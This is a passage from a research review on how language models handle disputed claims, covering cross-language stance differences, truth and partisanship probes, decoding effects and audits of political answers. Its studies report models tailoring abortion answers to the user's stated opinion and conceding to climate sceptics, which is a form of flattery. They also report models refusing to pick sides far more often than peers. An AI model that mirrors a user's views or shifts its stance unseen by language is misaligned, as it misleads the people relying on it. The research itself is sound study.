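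Only 4.6 percent of the answers presented a single inventor as settled fact. In 60.5 percent, the credit was fully open, and the rest named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or a dispute. So the models had mostly learned that these claims are disputed. But the language of the question affected who appeared in the answer:

| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language (%) | Named in the other languages (%) |
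|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99 | 98 |

Across all claimants, asking in the associated language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80 (95 percent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), after adjusting for answer length and other factors. For a claimant named in 66 percent of answers, that would raise the share to 78 percent. On open questions alone, the odds were multiplied by 3.01, presumably because a question that already names two rivals leaves less room for the language to affect who gets mentioned.

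The effect also held among claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, with an odds ratio of 1.49. Their names look the same everywhere, so the effect is not just a matter of models recognising names in their original script. Famous figures such as the Wright brothers gained almost nothing because nearly every answer named them anyway.

Users see no sign that the answer depends on the language. Someone who asks about the aeroplane in Portuguese has about a four-in-five chance of reading about Santos-Dumont, compared with two in three in the other languages. Either answer will probably mention a dispute, so neither will look incomplete.

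Guey and colleagues suspect that the cause is text in each language, but their one test of this gave it little support. Adjusting for the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question lowered the odds ratio only from 1.59 to 1.50. News, schoolbooks and forums may matter more than Wikipedia, because people often translate Wikipedia articles from one language to another. No human coders checked the labels, but a second model agreed with the first on 98.4 percent of decisions about who was named.

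### American and Chinese models

Questions about inventions are a mild test of whether models answer differently across languages. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared two American and two Chinese models on 30 issues about the United States, taken from Chinese news, and 30 about China, taken from American news. They put each issue into 100 writing requests from *IssueBench*, using three framings in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the responses by stance.

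The published shares give the following scores (favourable minus unfavourable, in percentage points):

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | 23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | 28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

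On issues about China, all four models were critical on balance in English and more favourable in Chinese, with three of them becoming favourable on balance. In English, the two Chinese models were nearly as critical as the American ones. Switching to Chinese moved the Chinese models' scores by more than 40 points, compared with 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama.

Issues about the United States don't fit this pattern. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. DeepSeek and Qwen did become less favourable on the American issues in Chinese, but both American models became more favourable. The choice of issues may explain part of this. The American list includes "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", and a text that supports that is not pro-American.

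Lim and Röttger also measured how much the distributions of stances differed. Changing the language made slightly more difference on average than changing the developer's country (0.066 versus 0.056, on a scale where 0 means identical). The comparison between developers' countries is weaker than the one between languages because it includes only two models from each country. A developer's country also affects both the pretraining text and the post-training.

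### Languages that hardly differ

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found very few differences between models' answers in different languages. They gave 15 models the 239 European policy statements from Ceron's earlier work in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and analysed the six models that answered reliably. No language differed significantly from English in overall political lean. Differences on specific issues were rare, though answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more supportive of environmental protection than those in English.

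They then trained two of the models on English party manifestos to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. If the models had a separate set of opinions for each language, training in English would not have changed their opinions in the other four.

Results from Switzerland are more mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss referendums to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the questions, and Mistral on only 50.0 percent. Mistral answered yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, but it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions. Few people write in Romansh, so these results may reflect poor handling of the language more than the views of its speakers.

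These findings are compatible with the Chinese ones. In both Germany and Italy, some parties want stricter environmental rules and others oppose them, so most of the disagreement is within each language. On Taiwan or Tibet, much of the disagreement is between Chinese text from the mainland and text in English. Western European languages also share an alphabet and many tokens, and the effects of training Llama on scripted news spread most to languages that shared tokens with the articles. Still, opinion surveys find differences between Western European countries, and the models didn't reproduce them.

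### Training text, later training, or a guess about the user

Translation is the simplest alternative explanation, because a question and its translation rarely mean exactly the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by writing the same Chinese sentences in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in traditional characters described genocide and camps. Using a classifier trained to tell censored from uncensored writing, they found signs of censorship in the output of every model they tested.

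Post-training could also produce different stances in different languages. Chinese law requires chatbots to respect official positions, and developers may enforce this mainly in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a US government test of a Chinese model, found that the model's answers matched about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. In the study by Lim and Röttger, DeepSeek's refusal rate on China issues also rose from 0.5 percent in English to 3.7 percent in Chinese, and Qwen's rose from 1.7 to 5.3 percent, while the American models' rates barely changed.

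This explanation is less convincing for American models, whose makers have no obvious reason to train them to praise Xi Jinping in Chinese. But post-training done mostly in English could create a gap by accident, if it changed the English answers more than the Chinese ones. Weeber and colleagues found no such gap, but they compared only five Western languages. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that pretraining text alone can create a gap, because all the copies had identical post-training.

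A model might also infer from the language who is asking and tailor its answer to that person. If this were the only way language affected answers, it should have little effect once the person's nationality is stated. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested prompt language and stated nationality on questionnaires about morals and values. Prompting in Chinese and telling the models that they were from China each had a separate effect, moving their answers closer to those of Chinese participants. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes cases on everyday topics in which the language of the prompt outweighed an explicitly stated user identity.

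Stating a political identity can even cause a model to answer differently in different languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models five Argentine political identities, such as Peronist, in English, Spanish and French. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear differences between languages without an identity, but it showed clear differences with four of the five identities.

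So a guess about the user may be part of the explanation but is unlikely to be all of it. That guess also depends partly on the training text, since a model can only have learned there what a Russian speaker is likely to think. Comparing Chinese scripts doesn't rule out such a guess, because simplified characters suggest a reader from the mainland. A better test would keep the language of the answer fixed and change only the language of the question. Guey and colleagues couldn't do this because their models nearly always replied in the language of the question. Ahmed and colleagues designed the reverse test, asking in English and requesting an answer in one script or the other.

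### One stance or several?

The results are consistent with each model having a baseline position that shifts with the language. Debevc and colleagues tested models in 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass, no more than reversing one or two answers would. When they assigned the models different ideologies, the ideologies usually kept the same positions relative to one another in every language. On Ukraine, the shifts were large but never changed which side the model's answers favoured.

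Models often answered questions about China differently depending on the language, so here it makes sense to speak of two stances. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini had perfect scores in both languages, which shows that a bilingual model doesn't have to have two stances. The paper counts the other 15 as inconsistent, but at least one of them, Qwen3 Max, was consistent across languages, scoring zero out of ten in both.

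A single score can hide such a split. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the China issues average −4.4 across the two languages, which looks close to neutral, but its English texts were mostly neutral or critical, while its Chinese texts had more praise than criticism.

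## Does a model represent internally that a claim is disputed?

A model's answers don't show everything it has learned. A chatbot that always gives the same unqualified answer about fluoride may still have learned that people disagree about it. Researchers can look for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They have found that activations reflect whether a simple statement is true and which political side a text comes from, but nobody appears to have isolated a signal that marks a claim as disputed.

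### How a probe works

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To train a probe, researchers run labelled sentences through the model, save these numbers, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from them. The most common kind is linear:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a probe trained on true and false statements about cities scores new true statements higher than new false ones, the activations must contain something that separates true from false statements. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can use to steer the model's writing, as in the 4chan experiment.

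Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used this method on three small open models. They gave each model the start of a statement by each of 552 American politicians, ending "In 2019, [name] said that". Each politician's label was a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from voting records. For Llama 2 7B, they trained one probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), using half of the politicians for training and the other half for testing. The best probe's ranking of the politicians had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking by score.

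A high score like this can mislead because a probe with so many numbers per sentence can fit noise. Kim and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels and retraining, and the correlation dropped to about 0.15. A probe can also pick up something simpler than its label. The two parties hardly overlap on the voting scale, so a probe that detected only a politician's party, and ranked the members of each party at random, would still reach about 0.75 if the parties were equal in size. The 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects finer differences of opinion.

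The transfer test is more convincing. Without further training, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings, so they evidently capture something more general than a list of politicians.

A model might not use the information that a probe finds, and steering tests whether it does. When Kim and colleagues pushed the activations in the conservative direction, the models wrote more conservative essays. The correlation between the strength of the push and the essays' rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models.

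### What there might be to find

A model trained on thousands of arguments about fluoridation might represent the claim "fluoridation is safe" as a point on a single scale from false to true, with disputed claims somewhere in the middle. But a claim the model had learned nothing about could also be in the middle.

The model might instead represent who believes what, so that its activations mark the claim as true in a health department text and false in a campaign leaflet. Those representations contain enough information to describe the dispute, but the model might never combine them to represent that the claim is disputed.

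Or the model might have a separate signal for contested claims. It would be strong for claims about fluoridation and abortion, and weak for claims about the capital of France or a town that doesn't exist. Only a signal like this would directly represent that a claim is disputed.

### How reliable is the truth signal?

Probes are very good at separating simple true statements from simple false ones. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial claims based on Wikipedia. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified 94 to 99 percent of new claims correctly.

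This success depends on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so that a failure would reflect the model's activations rather than a probe that had seen only normal text. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

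On one set of plain statements, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or more and fell as the wording became less typical of the model's training data. The truth signal weakened in all four datasets, and it weakened just as fast for questions the model could answer correctly. The rate of decline varied widely between models. In one comparison, the signal declined fastest in Llama 3.1 70B and hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B.

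Some of these changes are artificial, since users rarely type random punctuation. But translation is common, and it weakened the signal even though the translated text was no less typical by the researchers' measure. A truth signal that appears for a familiar slogan could therefore be missing when someone rewords the claim.

Heavy repetition may add to the problem. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) trained a small model on statements about invented categories. The model was less able to adjust a statement to context after seeing it repeated verbatim than after seeing a varied mixture of examples and exceptions. The study did not test disputed claims, but slogans are also repeated verbatim.

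*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) raises a more basic objection to most truth probes. These probes have only two classes, so they must call every statement true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about it. Researchers also take the labels from the real world, which may differ from what the model learned. They usually read only the activations at the last token, although the decisive word may come earlier.

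Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave 16 open models three kinds of statements. "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true, and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" is false. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither, because both places are made up. Even when the common two-class probes were allowed to abstain, they often labelled made-up statements true or false with high confidence. They also did worse on subjects outside their training data, and in some settings asking the model worked better. The best results came from a new probe that examines every token and has a separate detector for each class.

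The new probe's directions for true and false had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 a right angle. This is also evidence against placing true and false at opposite ends of a single scale, because their directions would then be exact opposites.

The made-up statements also had a distinct signal, but it probably doesn't indicate dispute. The paper counts a statement as neither true nor false for a model if the model's support for it and for its denial both fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and support is 0.05 on each side for a claim about a made-up town and 0.5 on each side for a claim about fluoridation. Both count as "neither", although the training data contains nothing about the town and a great deal about fluoridation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as a case that two-class probes can't handle, but all their "neither"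 statements use invented names, so their detector may partly respond to the strangeness of words like "Staakess".

### Truthful authors or truthful style?

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, so it is puzzling that models have a truth signal at all. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that builds on Andreas's work with imaginary authors. No author is right about everything, but some are usually right, and these authors may resemble one another in style and in what else they assert. If a model groups them into a "truthful persona", it can predict what they would write about a subject even when its training data contains nothing they wrote about it.

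Joshi and colleagues looked for this persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations on the question, before it had written any of the answer. The probe's F1 score was about 65 percent, which is better than guessing but modest.

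Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. By the researchers' own ratings, training Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the questions raised its share of truthful answers on the rest from 32 to 58 percent. Training it on false answers lowered that share to 7 percent. The questions had no facts in common, so Alpaca must have learned something general.

It may have learned something quite shallow, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. False training did carry over, lowering the score to 31 percent.

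To test whether the persona comes from the training text, Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. Every equation started with a token that identified its author. In one corpus, some authors used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time for every operator, and the others used it at most 20 percent of the time. In another corpus, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors.

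Probes for truthfulness worked better in models trained on the corpus with the two groups. The researchers also held back one operator for some of the authors. With groups in the corpus, the model used the operator's true meaning for authors who had been truthful so far. Without groups, it used the false meaning even for the most truthful of these authors, apparently because the most similar author in the corpus used that meaning.

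A shared record among authors can produce a truth signal in a toy corpus, but it is unclear which shared features define the persona in a real model. Joshi and colleagues accept that they might be superficial features of truthful text. Their question probe supports this doubt. A question doesn't contain its answer, and they think the probe probably picks up style or false assumptions. The preference for newspaper style that Li and colleagues found would also fit this explanation. Such a persona may give little guidance in a public dispute, since both sides often have formal writers who are reliable on other subjects.

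### Which side a text comes from

The evidence that models represent political sides is stronger. In one example, Kim and colleagues had Mistral 7B write an essay on immigration and applied a probe to each token. The essay covered both sides, and the probe's score moved in the liberal direction during the arguments for immigration and in the conservative direction during the arguments against it. The model's activations thus reflected which side it was arguing. The researchers looked only at examples and did not measure how often this happens.

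A model's activations can contain much more information about partisanship than its answers show. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and asked for each author's party. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time, while a probe on one of its middle layers had an AUC of 0.945. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but the parties' average probe scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart, which would give an accuracy of about 83 percent if the scores followed bell curves. The probe still had an advantage, because it learned from a huge set of labelled tweets while the model had to answer without examples. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes a similar mismatch for facts, in which a model answered that the singer Sting is a police officer while a probe on its activations favoured "no".

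Tam also steered the model by pushing its activations left or right along the partisan direction. Given the words "Medicare for All would", the model praised a fairer health system when pushed left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Removing the partisan direction did not make the model neutral. It then completed the same prompt with a conservative argument, while some other completions still leaned left. A single direction evidently misses part of what the model has learned about politics. Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up different political concepts.

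Kozlowski and colleagues combined the two lines of research by applying truth probes to a model playing a partisan. They trained the probes on Llama 3.1 8B with no assigned role, then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. On uncontroversial claims, the probes' accuracy stayed high in both roles, though one of the three fell from 97 to 88 percent in the conservative role.

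The role made a large difference on 360 statements about subjects such as election integrity and Covid-19. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86 percent with no role, 98 percent in the liberal role and below 50 percent in the conservative role. Moral judgements changed even more. Depending on the probe, the median probability of "acceptable" for actions that conservatives tend to approve of was 3 to 21 percent in the liberal role and 67 to 97 percent in the conservative role.

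These roles seem to draw on each side's writing. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models, which represent a word by the words that appear near it, on either liberal or conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. They compared how concepts such as soft and hard or good and bad relate to each other on each side. Across eight language models, the differences between the two roles correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the two word models. This fits the idea that a model learns both sides' associations in pretraining and that the prompt determines which ones it uses.

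The result is good evidence that the model represents who believes what, and it suggests a test for disputes. The model represents a claim as dependent on the speaker if the claim's truth score changes with the role, and as common ground if the score stays the same. The test would miss disputes that don't follow party lines. It could also understate others, because the probes rated many conservative claims untrue in both roles, and the model rarely denied climate change even as a conservative, although many real people do.

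### Two answers in one memory

A model can also hold two answers without linking them to political sides. In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to read the answer itself from the last layer, just before the model wrote it. Whether or not the author was truthful, the probes recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 percent. They recovered answers to an unrelated operation in at most 48 percent of cases. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output one.

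Pham and colleagues examined where this choice happens in the models they had trained on contradictory biographies. They decoded the activations after each layer as if it were the last, which gives a prediction at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the late rise in uncertainty began at about layer 40 of 48. The conflict also appeared in the final layers of the other three models.

The researchers then tried to make each model switch to the answer it had not given. One method replaced the attention output of a whole layer with that of a copy of the model trained without contradictions. Another found the attention heads that supported only the desired answer and amplified them fivefold. The researchers repeated both tests after training the models on contexts from *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a dataset of real facts. Some facts are static, some change over time, and some are disputable, meaning the answer depends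 on viewpoint. The table shows how often the model switched to the other answer.

| Model | One layer replaced: biographies (%) | One layer replaced: DynamicQA (%) | Heads amplified: biographies (%) | Heads amplified: DynamicQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 98.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 98.8 | 73.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 99.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 97.0 | 55.5 |

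The unstated version was nearly always recoverable for invented people and usually recoverable for real facts. Real facts are probably harder to switch because the models had already been trained on uncontrolled amounts of text about both answers. But the DynamicQA figures don't isolate disputes. The contexts seem to come from all three kinds of fact, and the researchers created each contradiction by swapping in an alternative answer.

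Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads that deal with conflict in general, which is the closest anyone has come here to searching for a dispute signal. They replaced the output of the heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts. This switched the answer in only 5 to 52 percent of the biographies and 3 to 29 percent of the DynamicQA cases. They conclude that separate parts of the network probably retrieve each answer and the model gives the stronger one, with no common mechanism for handling the contradiction. But the search could have missed a shared mechanism, because it was coarse and covered only attention heads, although other components also store facts.

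### Uncertain, outdated or disputed?

Conflicting memories affect a model's output. According to Pham and colleagues, the DynamicQA research found that models were less certain about disputable facts than about static ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes the measure, semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to one question vary in meaning.

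High entropy has several possible causes, though. A model may give several names for a country's prime minister because the office has changed hands. It may guess a different birthplace each time it is asked about an obscure person. Its answers about abortion may vary because people disagree about it. The entropy could be the same in all three cases.

Evidence from consistency has a similar problem. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that chat models answered more consistently on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Across questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, and GPT-4o was about 17 percent more consistent. Controversy evidently affects what models write, but a model could answer reworded questions differently without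 recognising that a claim is disputed.

Training text contains the clues a model would need to recognize that a claim is disputed, and next-word prediction rewards using them. *Controversy in Context* (2019) reports that the sentences that mention a concept are enough to predict how controversial it is, about as accurately as more complex methods of the time. Some of this accuracy came from subject matter, since many controversial concepts concern religion, but controlling for subject matter reduced it only slightly.

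A stricter test is whether a model can predict how much people will disagree about a particular text. If a share p of raters call a comment offensive, the variance of their ratings is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance for offensive language. But the models often underestimated disagreement where raters held opposing views, and these cases are the most like a public dispute.

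Variance also doesn't show which side is larger. In an example from *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), 20 percent of raters say yes and a model predicts 80 percent. Both have a variance of 0.16, so the model gets a perfect score for predicting disagreement even though it gets the majority wrong.

If a model's labels for a text change between prompts, that can be a rough sign that people disagree about the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), labels from several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, varied more between prompts on texts that human coders disagreed about. Mistral's labels varied less on those texts, so this sign does not work for every model.

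A model can therefore contain information about what each side of a dispute asserts, and sometimes roughly how opinion divides, without showing it in an ordinary answer. A probe could help to show whether the model also marks a claim internally as disputed. Researchers would train the probe on disputed, settled and made-up claims about the same subjects, then test it on new subjects, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising words like "abortion". Steering along the probe's direction should make the model more likely to mention that people disagree, without favouring either side. Varying the amount of pretraining text that describes disputes would then show whether the signal depends on such text. In a similar test, adding 4chan posts to the pretraining data slightly sharpened a model's representation of toxicity.

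## When does a model that has read both sides give only one?

A model can learn what each side of a dispute asserts and still give everyone who asks the same side. Decoding explains part of this. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "good" after "Fluoridation is a" and 0.3 to "bad". If the software always picks the most likely token, every user reads "good". They would read the same word if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, so they can't tell how strongly the model favors it.

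### How decoding turns a lean into a rule

Chatbots usually draw tokens at random instead, and the temperature T changes the ratio between two answers as follows:

new ratio = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/T)

| Temperature | Answers that say "good" (%) | Answers that say "bad" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 3 |
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 100 | 0 |

Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95 percent and drops the rest. If the fluoride corpus has 700 documents that say "good", 300 that say "bad" and 50 that say "disputed", the first two answers make up 95.2 percent. A model that matched these frequencies would then never output "disputed", although it gave that answer a probability of nearly 5 percent.

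Sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p would restore the 70 to 30 split across users, but each user would still get only one side. This is because the model continues from its own words, and a text that opens with "good" usually goes on to argue for that side. Sampling can't put both sides into one answer unless the model already gives such answers a reasonable probability.

### Assistants that repeat themselves

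Many finished assistants give the same side each time they are sampled. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent.

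Raising the temperature can't fix this. Two answers with a 70 to 30 split differ by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 nats in log-probability, but on some of the tasks GPT-4o's two most likely answers differed by more than 14 nats. Reducing a 14-nat gap to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 16.5, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

GPT-4o could describe the 70 to 30 distribution correctly in a single call, but this is weak evidence of knowledge because the prompt had just stated the percentages. The study's test on opinion surveys is better evidence because the model had to supply the figures itself. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys as 100 imaginary Americans, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. Each of 100 pairs of persona and question was run 50 times, and for 57 pairs all 50 answers were identical.

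One real person would probably repeat an answer too. But many people share any given set of six traits, and they don't all agree, so a model that represented them well would vary its answers. The pooled answers were also far from the survey results. Jang and colleagues measured the distance by total variation, the share of responses that would have to change for two distributions to match. It was 0.46 for the pooled personas and 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the public's answers directly. The direct estimate was still imperfect, but it showed that the model had learned more about the spread of opinion than its answers in character reflected. Gong and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-4o-mini.

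Varying the prompt reduced the distance more than raising the temperature did. The distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36 when the researchers shuffled the answer options, rephrased the questions and moved the persona's description. So a model can give the same answer 50 times to one wording and a different answer when the options are reordered. Repeating a single prompt makes a model's stance look more settled than it is.

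### Dilemmas that divide people

If models narrow a range of views to one, the effect should be greatest where people disagree most. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,262 personal dilemmas based on psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For each dilemma, ten people picked the better of two courses of action, and each of 25 models gave free-form advice 20 times.

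The models differed most from people on the dilemmas where the ten people split evenly. On these, an average of more than 91 percent of a model's 20 answers recommended the same action. Models from different families also tended to agree with each other. When ten of them each gave one answer, at least 83 percent of the answers recommended the same action.

Chance alone would produce some agreement. The more common side averages 59 percent in 20 coin tosses and 62 percent in ten. The models were well above both. I put more weight on the comparison of ten models with ten people, because the other compares one model's repeated answers with those of different people, each of whom might have been just as consistent if asked 20 times.

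The prompt required the models to recommend only one action, so the experiment shows what happens when a user insists on a clear answer, but not how often a model would otherwise explain that the choice is difficult. The experiment also concerns personal advice, such as whether to confront a friend, rather than public disputes.

Agreement among models doesn't mean their answer is better. Even where at least eight of the ten people chose the same action, some leading models recommended the opposite 15 to 20 percent of the time.

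### Firm answers that contradict each other

On public controversies, models are often just as consistent but don't always agree with one another. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They had nine models choose between two positions, using six neutral wordings and 15 trials of each. They tested five of the models on all the issues and, to save money, the other four on only the ten that divided the first five most.

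In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same position at least 95 percent of the time before it had seen any arguments. On 21 issues, including bans on books in schools and vaccine mandates by employers, all five models nearly always chose the same side.

On 12 issues, at least two models were more than 80 percentage points apart. For example, Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured American drone strikes, and Grok 3 mini strongly opposed them. Seven models overwhelmingly favoured withdrawing the American penny, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured keeping it in every trial.

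Large English web corpora are very similar, so opposite answers this firm are unlikely to come from equally large differences in the models' training data. Small differences could be enough, because if one model leaned 55 to 45 and another leaned 45 to 55, always selecting the more likely answer would make them appear to disagree completely. Post-training could also have made their answers diverge. The benchmark can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether a model would have mentioned the other side, because the prompts forced a choice. The five models chose the "pro" position on 58 to 79 percent of the issues, which may partly reflect a tendency to say yes.

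Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose. It refused in 83.3 percent of trials on gun control, 74.4 percent on reparations for slavery and 37.8 percent on abortion, while the other models refused 0.2 percent of the time on average. The refusals disappeared when the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to avoid giving its own political views. If so, that training evidently didn't extend to prompts that contained arguments.

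Arguments in the prompt also changed the models' answers. Without any, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues. It always favoured removal when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2 percent of trials when given only arguments against it. Adding a single opposing argument sometimes had a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, when given only arguments against it. With one argument in favour added, it gave a negative verdict in only 6.7 percent of trials.

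A model's firm answer when it is shown no arguments is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot will write after a web search, because the search results largely determine the balance of arguments it sees. Some arguments also backfired, such as one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban, which made Llama 3.1 8B 12 points more favourable to the ban.

### Newer models and the person asking

Developers have since replaced all nine of these models. In the most detailed test of newer models, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems in 2026. In most of them, the user first revealed an opinion over several turns of small talk. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, 10 means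 legal in all cases, and on climate change it means full agreement with the scientific consensus.

Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, even one that sets out both sides at length. A high refusal rate in this table can therefore reflect answers that tell the user about the dispute.

| System | Abortion: took no position (%) | Abortion: average scores across user groups | Climate: answers to strong sceptics | Climate: answers to strong believers |
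|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4.8 to 8.4 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | mostly moderate | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 0.1 to 8.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 6.7 to 8.4 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | no positions | 9.47 | 10.00 |

GPT-5.5 usually took a position on abortion, and the user's own opinion influenced which one. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle of the scale. The model's training had evidently covered both sides.

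The other systems mostly took no position on abortion, so their average scores are based on few answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek and Mistral had often shown a lean before the user asked the final question, which a test that scored only the answer to it would have missed. In their last replies while the user was still explaining a view, DeepSeek averaged 2.9 with strong conservatives and 6.9 with strong liberals, and Mistral averaged 3.7 and 8.3.

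On climate change, four of the six systems gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer. Nearly half of Gemma's answers to sceptics took no position. Grok's answers to sceptics usually conceded that the problem was less severe than scientists say, and about a quarter sided with them outright. These two systems came closer to false balance, or worse, with the users who most needed the scientific finding.

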